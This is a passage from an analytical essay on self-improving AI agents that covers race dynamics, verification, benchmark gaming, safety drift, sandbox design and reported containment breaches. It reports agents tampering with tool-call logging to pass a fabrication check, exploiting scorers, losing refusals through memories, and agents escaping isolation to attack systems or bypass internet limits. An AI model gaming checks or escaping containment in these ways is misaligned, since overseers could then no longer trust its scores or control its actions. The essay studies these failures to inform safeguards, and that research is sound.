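| A starts | $1-2r,\ 1-2r$ | $1-r,\ -r$ |
| A waits | $-r,\ 1-r$ | $0,\ 0$ |

If B starts, A gets $1-2r$ by starting and $-r$ by waiting, a difference of $1-r$. If B waits, the difference is again $1-r$. So A should start if $r$ is below 1 and wait if it is above 1, whatever B does. Both parties prefer waiting together to starting together once $1-2r$ is negative, which happens when $r$ exceeds one half. Conitzer works through one example in each range:

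| Expected damage $r$ | Best choice for each party | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Start | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | Start | −1/2 |
| 3/2 | Wait | 0 |

Only the middle example is a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both sides would be better off if they both kept an agreement. In the last example A doesn't need an agreement, because if B starts anyway, A expects to lose 3/2 by waiting and 2 by joining in. Someone who thinks the risk is this high can't justify starting by pointing to a rival.

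This conclusion depends on the damage adding up. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, where self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does, whoever builds it. A second process then adds no danger. With $r$ at 3/2, the payoffs become:

| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| A waits | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

Now A should wait if B waits, but if B starts, A should start too and at least get the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer prefers the example of two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is that flammable, a single candle will burn it down. Neither would light one if they lived there alone, but a tenant who expects the other to light one gains nothing by holding back.

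How confident does A have to be that B will wait? If A puts the chance at $p$, waiting has an expected payoff of $-(1-p)r$, compared with $1-r$ for starting. Waiting is better when

$$p > \frac{1}{r}$$

When the expected damage is 1.5 times the benefit ($r = 3/2$), waiting is the better choice only if A is more than two-thirds sure that B will wait too. When it is ten times the benefit, A needs to be only 10% sure. But if A is certain that B will start, waiting is never the better choice in this version, however great the damage. This is why "they'll do it anyway" is such an effective argument.

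Conitzer expects the truth to lie between the two extremes. One way to model this is to have a second process add a fraction $k$ of the first one's damage. If B starts, A then gains $1-kr$ by starting too, so waiting is A's best choice whatever B does only if $kr$ is greater than 1. For example, if a second process adds half as much damage as the first, $r$ has to be greater than 2.

So waiting is the best choice for people who expect more damage than benefit to themselves, provided they also believe either that another project would add a lot of danger or that their rival is likely enough to wait. Many who favour going ahead would dispute that the damage would outweigh the benefit. But some accept that the risk is high, and dispute only that another project would add much danger and that their rival is likely enough to wait.

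The model leaves out the worry that waiting would mean falling behind China. Conitzer sets the value of a rival's success to zero and notes that another value wouldn't affect his argument. That holds if A loses the same amount whether or not it also starts, but people with this worry think that starting would prevent the loss. If A loses a further 1 by waiting while the rival starts, then in the additive version A should wait in that situation only when $r$ is above 2. When $r$ is between 1 and 2, the once-clear case for waiting becomes another problem of trust, because it now depends on whether the rival will wait too.

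Both parties in the model also agree on $r$, but real rivals may not. Conitzer doesn't offer an estimate, because he thinks nobody understands the risks well enough. He suspects that companies are heading for the bad outcome largely out of habit. They have always pushed ahead with weaker AI, so each expects the others to do the same with more dangerous systems.

### Checking that nobody has started

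If waiting depends on trust, each side needs a way to check what the other is doing. There appears to be no accepted method for showing that a laboratory is not running a self-improvement loop. Chen and colleagues surveyed the field and found that its most neglected area was measurement good enough for governance.

A nuclear inspector can look for highly enriched uranium, which has few civilian uses, but a self-improvement loop uses the same chips, code and coding agents as ordinary AI development. Large training runs are hard to hide because they occupy big data centers for months. Hardware verification, which would use the chips or data centers themselves to check what they are running, might confirm that a run matches what a company declared. But it wouldn't easily reveal whether a person or an AI system decided what to change in the training code, which inspectors would need to know to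 enforce a rule requiring human approval. Company records could show who made each decision, but inspectors would be relying on the company to keep them accurately.

Experiments on agent code are even harder to detect. An inspector watching data centers would have little chance of telling a $22,000 run like the Darwin Gödel Machine's from a software company's ordinary work.

The lack of a clear starting point makes this worse. Conitzer's working group soon found that it had to define the term. If a process counts even when people still carry out some steps, companies have arguably started already. If it counts only when no person is involved, a company could stay within the rule by having an employee approve whatever the system proposes. An inspector could verify every approval and still not know whether the employee understood what they were approving. Conitzer notes that people could create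 a clear line by defining one, which supporters of red lines want governments to do.

### Replies from supporters of a prohibition

Supporters of a prohibition generally don't rely on one company stopping alone. Aguirre also demands a binding law for Anthropic's competitors, which answers the objection about American rivals. Brakel wants hardware verification that could support a deal between the United States and China. Fortune reports that some experts favour an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides. Türk wants the two governments to align their rules so that competition doesn't lead to a race to the bottom, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

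The *Global Call* also points out that Cold War rivals agreed to limit nuclear and biological weapons despite deep distrust, and that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. These examples show that rivals can reach agreements, but they are weaker evidence that rivals will comply. The treaty on biological weapons has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program after joining it. Biological research is the closer comparison for AI, because a weapons laboratory can look much like a medical one.

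A group of countries could act without the two leading powers, as the organizers note others did in banning landmines. Their treaty would have no direct authority over most frontier companies, which are in the United States and China, but it could affect them through trade. The Beijing signatories propose making access to global markets depend on meeting common standards, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposes an international body that could set standards for verification and use market access to enforce them. The leaders who signed the September call represent some large markets, including Germany, Canada and Australia.

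*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the Beijing meeting, describes senior Chinese officials as enthusiastic when the scientists presented the red lines to them in 2024. The officials made no commitment, but their enthusiasm is a reason not to treat a Chinese refusal as certain.

Verification might also not need to be perfect. Under the condition $p > 1/r$, a government that thinks the damage would be ten times the benefit needs to be only slightly more than 10% confident that its rival is holding back. Inspectors who could find large undeclared training runs but miss small experiments might provide that much confidence. They would be less useful to a government that thinks the damage would only slightly exceed the benefit, because it would need to be almost certain.

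## Does a higher score mean a better system?

Most of the positions described so far rely at some point on tests, whose value as evidence depends on what a good result shows.

Selection on a benchmark protects the abilities that the benchmark measures, because an edit that damages one of them lowers the score and makes the program less likely to build on that version. Damage to anything else doesn't lower the score and may even raise it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks permission before every protected action. If no benchmark task involves a forbidden action, the check takes time without improving the score, so a version without it may look slightly better.

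As in the argument for requiring proof, small risks add up over many edits. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each adopted edit has a 2% chance of damaging some property that nobody tests. The chance that a lineage of 20 edits has damaged it is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

or about one in three. This assumes that every edit carries the same risk, that the risks are independent, and that no later edit repairs the damage. Repairs would lower the figure, and so would a shorter lineage. The best SWE-bench agent was six edits away from the original, which at the same rate would mean a risk of about 11%.

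Selection can also raise the rate. Suppose 2% of proposed edits do the damage but also save time, so the program is three times as likely to adopt them as to adopt harmless ones. About 5.8% of adopted edits would then be damaging, and the chance of at least one among 20 adopted edits would be about 70%.

### The hallucination experiment

In an appendix to the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues describe a clear example of a misleading score. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) was given a very long conversation, it tended to write out a tool command and an invented result as ordinary text, without calling the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it hadn't run any. The researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 iterations to see whether it could fix this.

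Each version attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, because an agent that fabricates results on one task will probably do so on others. Special markers in the log recorded every real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. On each task, a version could earn one point for not imitating tool calls and another for also using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

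Version 96 reached 1.67, or five of six points, by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use, which made fabrications easier to detect, and then tried several fixes, such as deleting a claimed result when the tool hadn't run. This keeps invented results out of the output but doesn't stop the model from inventing them.

Version 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, without solving the problem. It had changed how the agent recorded its tool use, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone, so the check could no longer detect a fabrication. This is objective hacking, often called reward hacking. It doesn't require an intention to deceive, because the system tries many edits and favours those that score well for whatever reason. An experimenter who looked only at the scores would have picked version 114 as the best of the run.

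Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent objective hacking. They report that it happened more often when the functions were visible, but they don't give rates. The check also relied on records the agent itself produced, which is probably the more basic weakness. One run on three tasks can show that this kind of failure happens, but not how common it is.

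### How far scores and real gains diverge

Experiments in an appendix to *SpecBench* (2026) give a better idea of how often a score rises without any gain in more realistic use. Agents repeatedly optimized pieces of code, and this happened in 73.8% of the runs on KernelBench, a set of tasks about speeding up code for graphics chips, and in 46.8% of the runs on ALE-Bench, which uses problems from programming contests. The share also rose from 26.4% after 10 optimization steps to 57.8% after 100. These agents were improving other programs, not themselves, but a self-modifying system also optimizes against a score over many steps.

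A score can also be inflated because the system found the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that scored 47 out of 47 on a test of contract analysis after finding saved results from earlier runs, which contained the expected answers. When the experimenters removed those files, the score fell to 32. They took away the agents' tools at the same time, so the missing answers may not explain the whole drop.

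Self-modification doesn't always widen the gap between a system's score and its real performance. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a program rewrite the code of a research agent for eight days. It made 99 proposals and accepted seven. The researchers then tested the agents on a kind of task not used in the selection, speeding up code for graphics chips, and put the results into real training programs to see how much of the measured speedup remained. The original agent engaged in reward hacking in 55% of the 38 tests and the final agent in 32%, although the selection rule included no criterion for reducing it.

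Their design may explain the improvement. The program graded each version on data that the research agent couldn't see, so a trick that worked only on the visible data didn't raise the score. The final version had also gained a standing reminder that a private test would score its solutions. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites caused the improvement, which was nine fewer cases out of 38 in a single lineage. The result shows that self-modification doesn't have to make cheating worse, but it's too little evidence to count on an improvement.

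### Safety drift without an attacker

Safety drift can happen even when the score is perfectly accurate.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for drift from four kinds of change: to the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow. It mostly compared systems before and after self-improvement, using safety tests that had no role in the improvement. The table shows one result for each kind of change. The figures for changes to the model come from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

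| Route | What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A computer-using agent trained itself on tasks of increasing difficulty | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | A coding agent stored strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | A program revised a coding workflow for 20 iterations | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
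| Tools | Agents wrote tools for one task and reused them on another | Unsafe outcomes in 25 cases, average of eight models | No earlier figure | 65.5% |

The result for tools shows that agents often write insecure tools and reuse them where security matters. It doesn't show a decline, because there was no earlier version to compare. In the memory experiment, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 45 percentage points, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by only 20 points, from 0.6% to 20.6%.

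None of the changes looked dangerous. The revised workflow generated three answers and selected one, which is a sensible way to improve code. But the selection step could favour the most detailed answer, and when the request is harmful, that answer may also be the most harmful. In another experiment, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for more than 50 rounds, so a safety test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60, its behaviour on the test questions had collapsed.

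Stored memories make the prompt longer, and long prompts can themselves make models behave worse. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explains the memory result. Agents collected memories from harmless tasks only, with the underlying model frozen. All seven models became less safe on all three safety tests, by between about 2 and 14 percentage points. In a further experiment, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful browser requests without memories and 51% with them. Replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length brought the rate down to 38%, which shows that the content of the memories was responsible for the increase.

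Safety declined partly because memories of successful tasks describe how to get things done and contain little about when to refuse. Greater competence also contributed. In 39% of the household cases where memories made Claude 4.5 Sonnet unsafe, they had mainly corrected the format of its output, so it could carry out a harmful instruction that it had previously tried and failed to follow. This is still a risk, but it differs from a loss of caution. The models showed no sign of recovering, and their safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

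*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-modifying agent with an otherwise identical agent that couldn't change itself. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's messages, health records and finances. A self-modifying agent could revise its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. The self-modifying agents completed more tasks than the unmodified ones (47.2% compared with 35.7%) but failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unmodified agents failed none.

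The zero is misleading, because an automated search had looked for tests that the unmodified agents passed and the modified ones failed. Across all 3,435 attempts made during the search, which is a fairer comparison, the self-modifying agents failed 32% of the time and the unmodified agents 24%. Only the self-modifying agent failed in 514 attempts, and only the unmodified agent failed in 242. Even this comparison may exaggerate the difference, since the search was looking for failures caused by self-modification. Changes to tools led to the most failures. One agent, for example, rewrote a tool so that it hid sensitive details only on request, instead of by default.

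The change is in the same direction in all these studies, but its size depends heavily on the model and the test. The agents adapted to ordinary tasks and nothing in the process rewarded safety, so the results show what happens by default. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) describes lasting faults produced with a contaminated benchmark, which are a separate problem because they came from deliberate interference.

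### Hidden and changing tests

The most common remedy is to keep the tests away from the system. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a setup that restores the scoring files to their original state before each evaluation, so edits to them can't affect the result. *Evo-Bench* (2026) runs its final test only after the chosen version is frozen, and never shows the results to the agent that proposes the edits. That agent still needs to see ordinary test results to diagnose problems, which gives it opportunities to cheat. The experimenters therefore also have a model check the full records of each run for signs of cheating.

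Another approach is to check each candidate before building on it. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a separate agent reads the code of every version that passes its tests and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Flagged versions can't be used to produce new ones. This could stop a trick from spreading through the archive, but the checking agent can be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports an edit that broke no rules and raised a score by matching the judge's preferred phrasing, without improving anything.

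A hidden test also becomes less reliable as the program keeps using it to select versions. Suppose, as another illustration, that 100 versions can each solve exactly half of all tasks, and that a program tests them all on the same 60 hidden tasks. Even though no version has seen the answers, the luckiest one will typically score about 66%, then fall back to 50% on new tasks.

Fresh tasks correct for this, which is why Wu and colleagues' statistical certificate requires new samples for each comparison. In the research-agent experiment, the final agent had the highest hidden grade in the run, and it equalled or beat a human-designed agent on all four outside benchmarks. But on two of the four, an earlier version with a lower grade did better. A higher score did mean a better system than the starting one, but it was a much less reliable guide to which of two good versions was better.

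Changing the test conditions can help, as can changing the tasks. For example, Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally setting a longer time limit. They do not say how quickly the gap between score and ability could grow if the system adapted to the schedule of these tests.

Hidden and changing tests make a score harder to cheat and less dependent on luck, but they don't widen what it measures. For example, keeping a programming test secret doesn't make it a better measure of whether an agent respects permissions.

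### Safety tests as a condition of selection

Safety needs its own tests, and a program can also use those tests to select versions of itself. *Harmony Harness* reports an experiment that selected versions of an agent's code by whether the programs it wrote were secure as well as working. On tests that the improving agent never saw, the resulting system wrote code that was both working and secure in 86.7% of cases when the tasks resembled those used in selection, and in 66.7% when they didn't. Two existing agents scored 26.7% and 43.3% on the unfamiliar tasks under the same grading. The comparison is rough because the agents used different underlying models, but selecting for security seems to have produced something more general than a set of memorized fixes. The 20-point drop on unfamiliar tasks suggests that protection weakens as tasks become less like those used in selection.

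Attempts to restore safety after the fact have been less successful. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, which raised its refusal rate for harmful requests from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In another case, extra safety training raised a self-trained model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of refusing harmful requests made agents safer, but the agents then also refused harmless requests. A selection rule would therefore have to test for helpfulness too, because one that counted only refusals would favour an agent that refused everything.

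*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* distinguishes between protecting users and repairing the lineage of versions. A safety check on the current code can keep an unsafe version from running, for instance by falling back on an earlier version that passes. But if the system keeps editing the unsafe code, the fault may remain. Recovery depends on which version the system edits next, so an archive is useful for safety only if the program returns to a sound version.

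All of this still depends on people choosing what to test. Researchers who had not thought to connect refunds with ratings would have had no reason to test for that connection. They could add a test after the collapse, but only because someone had noticed the collapse.

### Measuring drift without knowing what to look for

A general measure of drift could reduce this dependence. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a Goal Drift Index, which combines several signs that a system has moved away from its original goal. Its developers weighted these signs using examples that people had labelled as drift. They applied the index to a small model, Qwen3-8B, on tests of programming, truthfulness and mathematics. The index can flag a problem without a separate test for every possible fault, but its weights still depend on faults that people recognized.

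The research agenda *Supervising AIs improving AIs*, which Quintin Pope describes on behalf of a small team, goes further by proposing a way to find changes that nobody thought to test for. Researchers usually test a changed model with fixed sets of prompts, each designed for one property, such as toxic language, so they have to know in advance which properties matter. Pope proposes collecting many simulated conversations from a model and from the version before it, then having a program group them by content and another model label the groups. If 90% of the conversations in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" came from the newer version, the training probably made it more positive about geese.

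Pope presents this as a plan, not a tested method, but of all these remedies it comes closest to covering properties nobody thought of. It could also compare two versions of an agent with the same underlying model. Someone would still have to judge which differences were harmful, and the harmful behaviour would have to appear in the conversations.

Monitoring a system while it works avoids the need to provoke the behaviour in advance. Das and colleagues' monitor, which read an agent's written reasoning, stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures caused by changed instructions or memories, but only 55% of those caused by changed tools, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool it calls. The monitor also had to learn from labelled examples of risky reasoning.

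Rare behaviour is the hardest case for Pope's method. If a new version does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including it. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 conversations, and the researchers would need a new sample for every version they checked.

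## What does the sandbox contain?

Tests will always miss some faults, so researchers also rely on the sandbox to stop a faulty version from doing damage. They want it to contain three things. The first is harmful actions by agents during the run, such as deleting files or contacting other people's computers. The second is changes agents might make to the experiment's own rules, including the tests and the program that selects versions. The third is what leaves the experiment after the run, including released code, the improved agents and the ideas in the published paper.

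Isolation is most effective against harmful actions during the run. An agent with no network connection can't attack a website, however much it has rewritten itself. Isolation only partly protects the experiment's rules. If the scoring program runs outside the sandbox, an agent can't edit it but can still find an answer that a flawed scorer overrates. Isolation offers no protection from what people deliberately take out of the sandbox afterwards. For example, the Hyperagents version that inherited an instruction to skip certificate checks could follow it without escaping the sandbox, and anyone who put that agent to ordinary use would have taken the instruction along.

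### The safeguards in four experiments

The most explicit design comes from a one-person project. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent run from a laptop and a cloud account over several days in October 2026. The agent searches for better solutions to open problems, such as shorter quantum circuits, and can also rewrite its own prompts, tools and improvement procedure. The table compares its safeguards with those of three systems discussed earlier.

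| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Mendel Gödel Machine | Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Limited | No general access, but a copy of common software packages | None | Off by default; on while agents choose a problem or audit a new evaluator |
| File access | Can't modify the host computer | Restricted workspace | Host files are read-only | System files are read-only; scorers, hidden tests and passwords are absent |
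| Time and cost limits | Strict time and resource limits | Limits on time, memory and computation | 200 task attempts and 24 self-modifications | About an hour and $4 per agent run, plus a budget for each session |
| Closed to the system's edits | Underlying model, archive, selection rule | Underlying model, evaluator, task data, number of iterations and (in the main experiments) selection rule | Underlying model; private tests are also hidden | Scorers, hidden tests, archive, budgets, acceptance rules |
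| Human approval | Monitoring, but no approval of each edit | Oversight, but no approval of each edit reported | None reported | For unusually large gains and, outside autonomous mode, for new evaluators |

These are the researchers' own descriptions. None of the four papers' safety sections reports testing the sandbox by trying to break out of it.

The network row shows how much network access can vary between "sandboxed" experiments. Zhang and colleagues used commercial models that ran on the providers' computers, so an agent needed some outside connection, which may be why they describe its access as limited. The Mendel Gödel Machine used an open model that researchers can run on their own machines, which makes it easier to cut off network access completely.

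Short descriptions can also be ambiguous. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper's ethics statement restricts self-modification to the agent's "own Python codebase and evaluation harnesses", but the safety section mentions only the codebase. An agent that could edit the evaluation code could give itself any score. Zhang and colleagues probably didn't mean to allow this, but a reviewer who had only the ethics statement couldn't be sure.

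The Infinity Machine is the only one of the four with a reported spending cap for each agent. Ganesan added it after a single agent spent $7.15 and pushed a $10 session to $13.88. The program checks the total before each call to the model, so an agent can still exceed the cap by the price of one call.

### Letting the system edit the rules

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator fixed throughout, but in one experiment they let the newest agent rewrite the rule that picks which version to build on. The rule initially chose at random. Within a few iterations of every run, the agents replaced it with a standard method that favours high-scoring versions and rarely tried ones.

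The average test score across two tasks was 0.428 when selection stayed random, 0.491 when the agents could edit the selection rule, and 0.532 with the rule that people had written. With five runs per condition, the differences weren't statistically significant, so the order may be due to chance. But there is no evidence yet that researchers lose anything by preventing agents from editing the rule. Letting agents edit it also carries a clear risk, because a version that writes the rule could favour its own descendants whether or not they were any good.

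Zhang and colleagues eventually want to go further, and suggest that later systems might modify their evaluation procedures, then their execution environment, and finally their hardware. The execution environment includes the sandbox, and a system that could edit its sandbox would no longer be contained in any useful sense, because it could change the restrictions. In the same paper, they warn that today's safeguards may become strained or infeasible as self-improving systems grow more capable.

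### How the Infinity Machine protects its scores

Ganesan divides the system into two parts. The agent may edit the "genome", which contains whatever it might have a legitimate reason to change, such as its prompts and tools. It may not edit the "kernel", which contains anything that would let it change its own grade.

An agent works on a problem in a fresh sandbox and sees only a public score. The kernel then runs the solution in a separate sandbox. If a task has hidden test data, only the score on that data counts. The kernel also logs the agent's tool calls and ignores the agent's own account of what it ran. This avoids the weakness in the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment, where the check relied on records the agent produced.

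Changes to the genome have to pass a gate:

- An edit may touch at most 12 files, all of them in the genome. If a protected file differs by a single byte, the kernel rejects the edit without testing it.
- The new version then attempts two sets of tasks, one of which the improvement procedure hasn't seen. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, may not fall by more than 0.03 on either set.
- It may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current version.
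- If the score rises by more than 0.3, a person has to review the edit before the system can use it.

The last rule is unusual because it treats success as a warning sign. An agent whose score jumps from 0.5 to 0.85 may have made a breakthrough, but it may also have found a flaw in the test. The rule wouldn't catch a trick that raised the score by only 0.2.

The gate also compares each candidate with the version currently in use, so small losses can add up. Ten accepted edits that each lowered the score by 0.03 would lower it by 0.3 in total. Ten that each raised the cost by half would multiply it by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Comparing every candidate with the original version as well would prevent both. Like any benchmark, the gate can detect losses only in what its tasks measure.

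So far the gate has graded only one proposed change, which it rejected for doubling the cost. All of the project's discoveries came from the unmodified system. The gate's rules seem sensible, but one rejection can't show how well they would work over a long series of edits.

### Cheating inside the sandbox

Agents exploited the scorers four times, usually within a single iteration, even though the scorers were kept out of their reach. One task was to build the smallest neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers, and the score depended on how many adjustable numbers, or parameters, the network had. An agent took two and a half minutes to write four of its network's five parameters into the program as constants, which the scorer didn't count, and claim a network with one parameter. In another task, finding signs of planets in measurements of starlight, an agent noticed that the scorer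 put no limit on credit for isolated dips in brightness and submitted 240 of them.

These agents stayed inside the sandbox and edited only what they were allowed to edit. In two of the four cases, they described the loophole in their own reports before Ganesan spotted it in the scores, so reading those reports is an easy way to catch some cheating.

Ganesan admits that two of the project's own scorers remained exploitable for a full iteration before being fixed, and considers this kind of mistake a bigger remaining risk than the agent. Hiding test data doesn't help if the scorer that uses it has the same flaw as the public scorer. Ganesan saw no agent try to read hidden data or escape, but didn't search the logs systematically and so doesn't present this as a measured rate.

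New evaluators are a harder problem, because an agent that writes its own evaluator can make it easy to pass. Normally, a person must approve a new evaluator before it takes effect. In the system's autonomous mode, where an agent chooses the problem and writes the evaluator, three automatic checks replace human approval. The kernel runs the evaluator on cases with known answers. Another agent tries to fool the evaluator, and the kernel replays each attempt. After the search, an agent that has never seen the evaluator checks the winning solution with its own program.

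These checks worked well in the first of three autonomous runs. The task concerned a type of error-correcting code, and the task's author had taken 215 as the record to beat, but the auditing agent found a public solution with 223. Without the audit, the system could have rediscovered a known result and reported it as new.

In the second run, all of the checks missed a score that pointed the wrong way. The task was to find a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any input in order, for 31 inputs. Fewer comparisons are better, and the record is 180. The agent that wrote the task entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order:

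| Comparisons | Score as installed | Score as intended |
|---|---|---|
| 186 (a larger known network) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 180 (record) | 0.455 | 0.545 |
| 179 (would beat the record) | 0.364 | 0.636 |

If an agent had found a network with 179 comparisons, the system would have treated it as worse and left it out of the final report. No agent found a better network, so the error didn't affect the outcome. But if the score had measured safety, the same error would have made the program select its most dangerous versions. The checks had shown that the evaluator accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but not that it ranked them correctly, so Ganesan proposes adding a test of the score's direction.

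Human approval may not prevent this mistake either. Ganesan had made the same mistake earlier, when setting up a chip-design task, but noticed it and cancelled the run before any agent started.

### What leaves afterwards

The experimenters handle released material mainly through promises and advice. Zhang and colleagues did not use the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in real software development. They planned to leave components with elevated system access out of their public release and to include a sandbox by default. The Hyperagents release includes the prompts, logs and agents. Ganesan's agents could not publish anything, and a person took every external step.

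These measures make accidents less likely, but they can't control what someone does with a downloaded agent. Liu and colleagues discourage people from using theirs without restrictions, but nothing in the code can enforce that. The logs help reviewers find faults, but anyone else can also use them to learn which features helped and reproduce the improvements, perhaps without the code.

An agent can also be more capable outside the experiment than it was inside. Liu and colleagues took agent code that had evolved on SWE-bench with a small Qwen model and ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The evolved code had raised the Qwen model's score by 10 percentage points, and it raised the DeepSeek model's by 30, from 45.0% to 75.0%. Nobody had tested this second combination for safety, whatever the sandbox showed about the first. Liu and colleagues say that any use beyond general coding assistance needs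 its own safety evaluation.

### Are the models still limited enough?

In 2025 Zhang and colleagues said their work was safe because the models were limited and safeguards such as the sandbox were effective. The sandbox's effectiveness depends in part on the model's limits, since a sandbox that contains a weak model may not contain a stronger one. In 2026 several companies' agents acted outside environments meant to contain them.

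The largest case was the July attack on Hugging Face, which began during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026).

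The breaches Anthropic disclosed in July involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Harmful code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

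On September 20 an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that the company stopped that run. OpenAI also said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

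These incidents show that isolation can fail with current models, even at companies with far more security staff than a university group. They aren't evidence that self-modification makes escape more likely, because the companies were testing or training agents that weren't rewriting their own code or producing successors.

METR concluded that the agents in the July attack seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. This is especially relevant to experiments that hide their scorers. A hidden scorer protects the rules only as long as the sandbox contains the agents, and it also gives agents that pursue a high score something to look for outside.

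A test by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that stronger models may be more likely to exceed their instructions. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. All the attacks were simulated, and the institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking for the Astra test, so 29.2% isn't the rate to expect from the released model. Two models are also too few to establish a trend. Still, it would be hard to argue from results like these that models remain too limited to cause trouble.

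### How far small experiments differ

Researchers who run small experiments can reply that their work has little in common with these cases. Their models are often weaker, and they give their agents ordinary programming tools and ask them to fix bugs, not to break into computers. They also run far fewer agents, which leaves less to monitor and less scope for agents to work together. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, modified two to four at a time.

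The point about weaker models holds for the Mendel Gödel Machine but not for the Infinity Machine, which used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to solve problems and Claude Opus 5.5 to propose changes to the system. In late September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked these two models highest on its Intelligence Index. One person with a small budget can now run a self-modifying agent on some of the most capable models available.

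Ordinary tools can also be harmful. All four systems let agents run commands on a computer, and an agent that also has a network connection can do a great deal. The Infinity Machine turns the connection on when an agent tries to fool a new evaluator. The agent's target is a local program, and Ganesan reports no misuse, but the agent has internet access while under instruction to look for weaknesses. Downloading the reference material first and then disconnecting the agent would be safer, although the agent might then miss something like the public solution that the auditor found online.

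The difference in purpose probably matters most. An agent told to practise hacking is more likely to attack a real computer than one repairing a Python project. But METR's finding about the scorer weakens this defence, because every experiment that selects agents on a benchmark rewards a high score. OpenAI's September incident also happened in a training run, so hacking tests are not the only experiments that need secure isolation.

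Small projects have weaknesses too. When Ganesan started two autonomous runs in the same second, both used the same directory, so the sessions shared files when they should have been separate. Ganesan cancelled them and changed how the program names its sessions. Anthropic's breaches also came from misconfigured tests, which suggests that an ordinary setup mistake can matter as much as the model's ingenuity.

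The reply is convincing for a small model on the researchers' own machines, with no outside connection and a safety check on anything they release. It is much weaker for a group that switches to a leading commercial model but keeps the old sandbox and relies on the reasoning from 2025. Liu and colleagues ask for a new safety review before anyone gives their agents wider access. A more capable model should trigger the same review, even if nothing else in the experiment changes.

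## Do self-made improvements compound?

A safety review covers a system as it is at the time of the review. If the system can make itself better at improving itself, the review may be out of date before the experiment ends. How soon depends on whether each gain leads to a smaller or a larger one. If gains shrink, a contained experiment stays small, and its first few weeks give a fair idea of the rest. If they grow, the results and safety record of past runs are a poor guide to later ones.

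### The threshold

Call the first gain 1, and suppose that every gain makes possible another one $r$ times its size. After $n$ rounds, the total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1} = \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

| Rounds | Total if each gain returns 0.8 | Total if each gain returns 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
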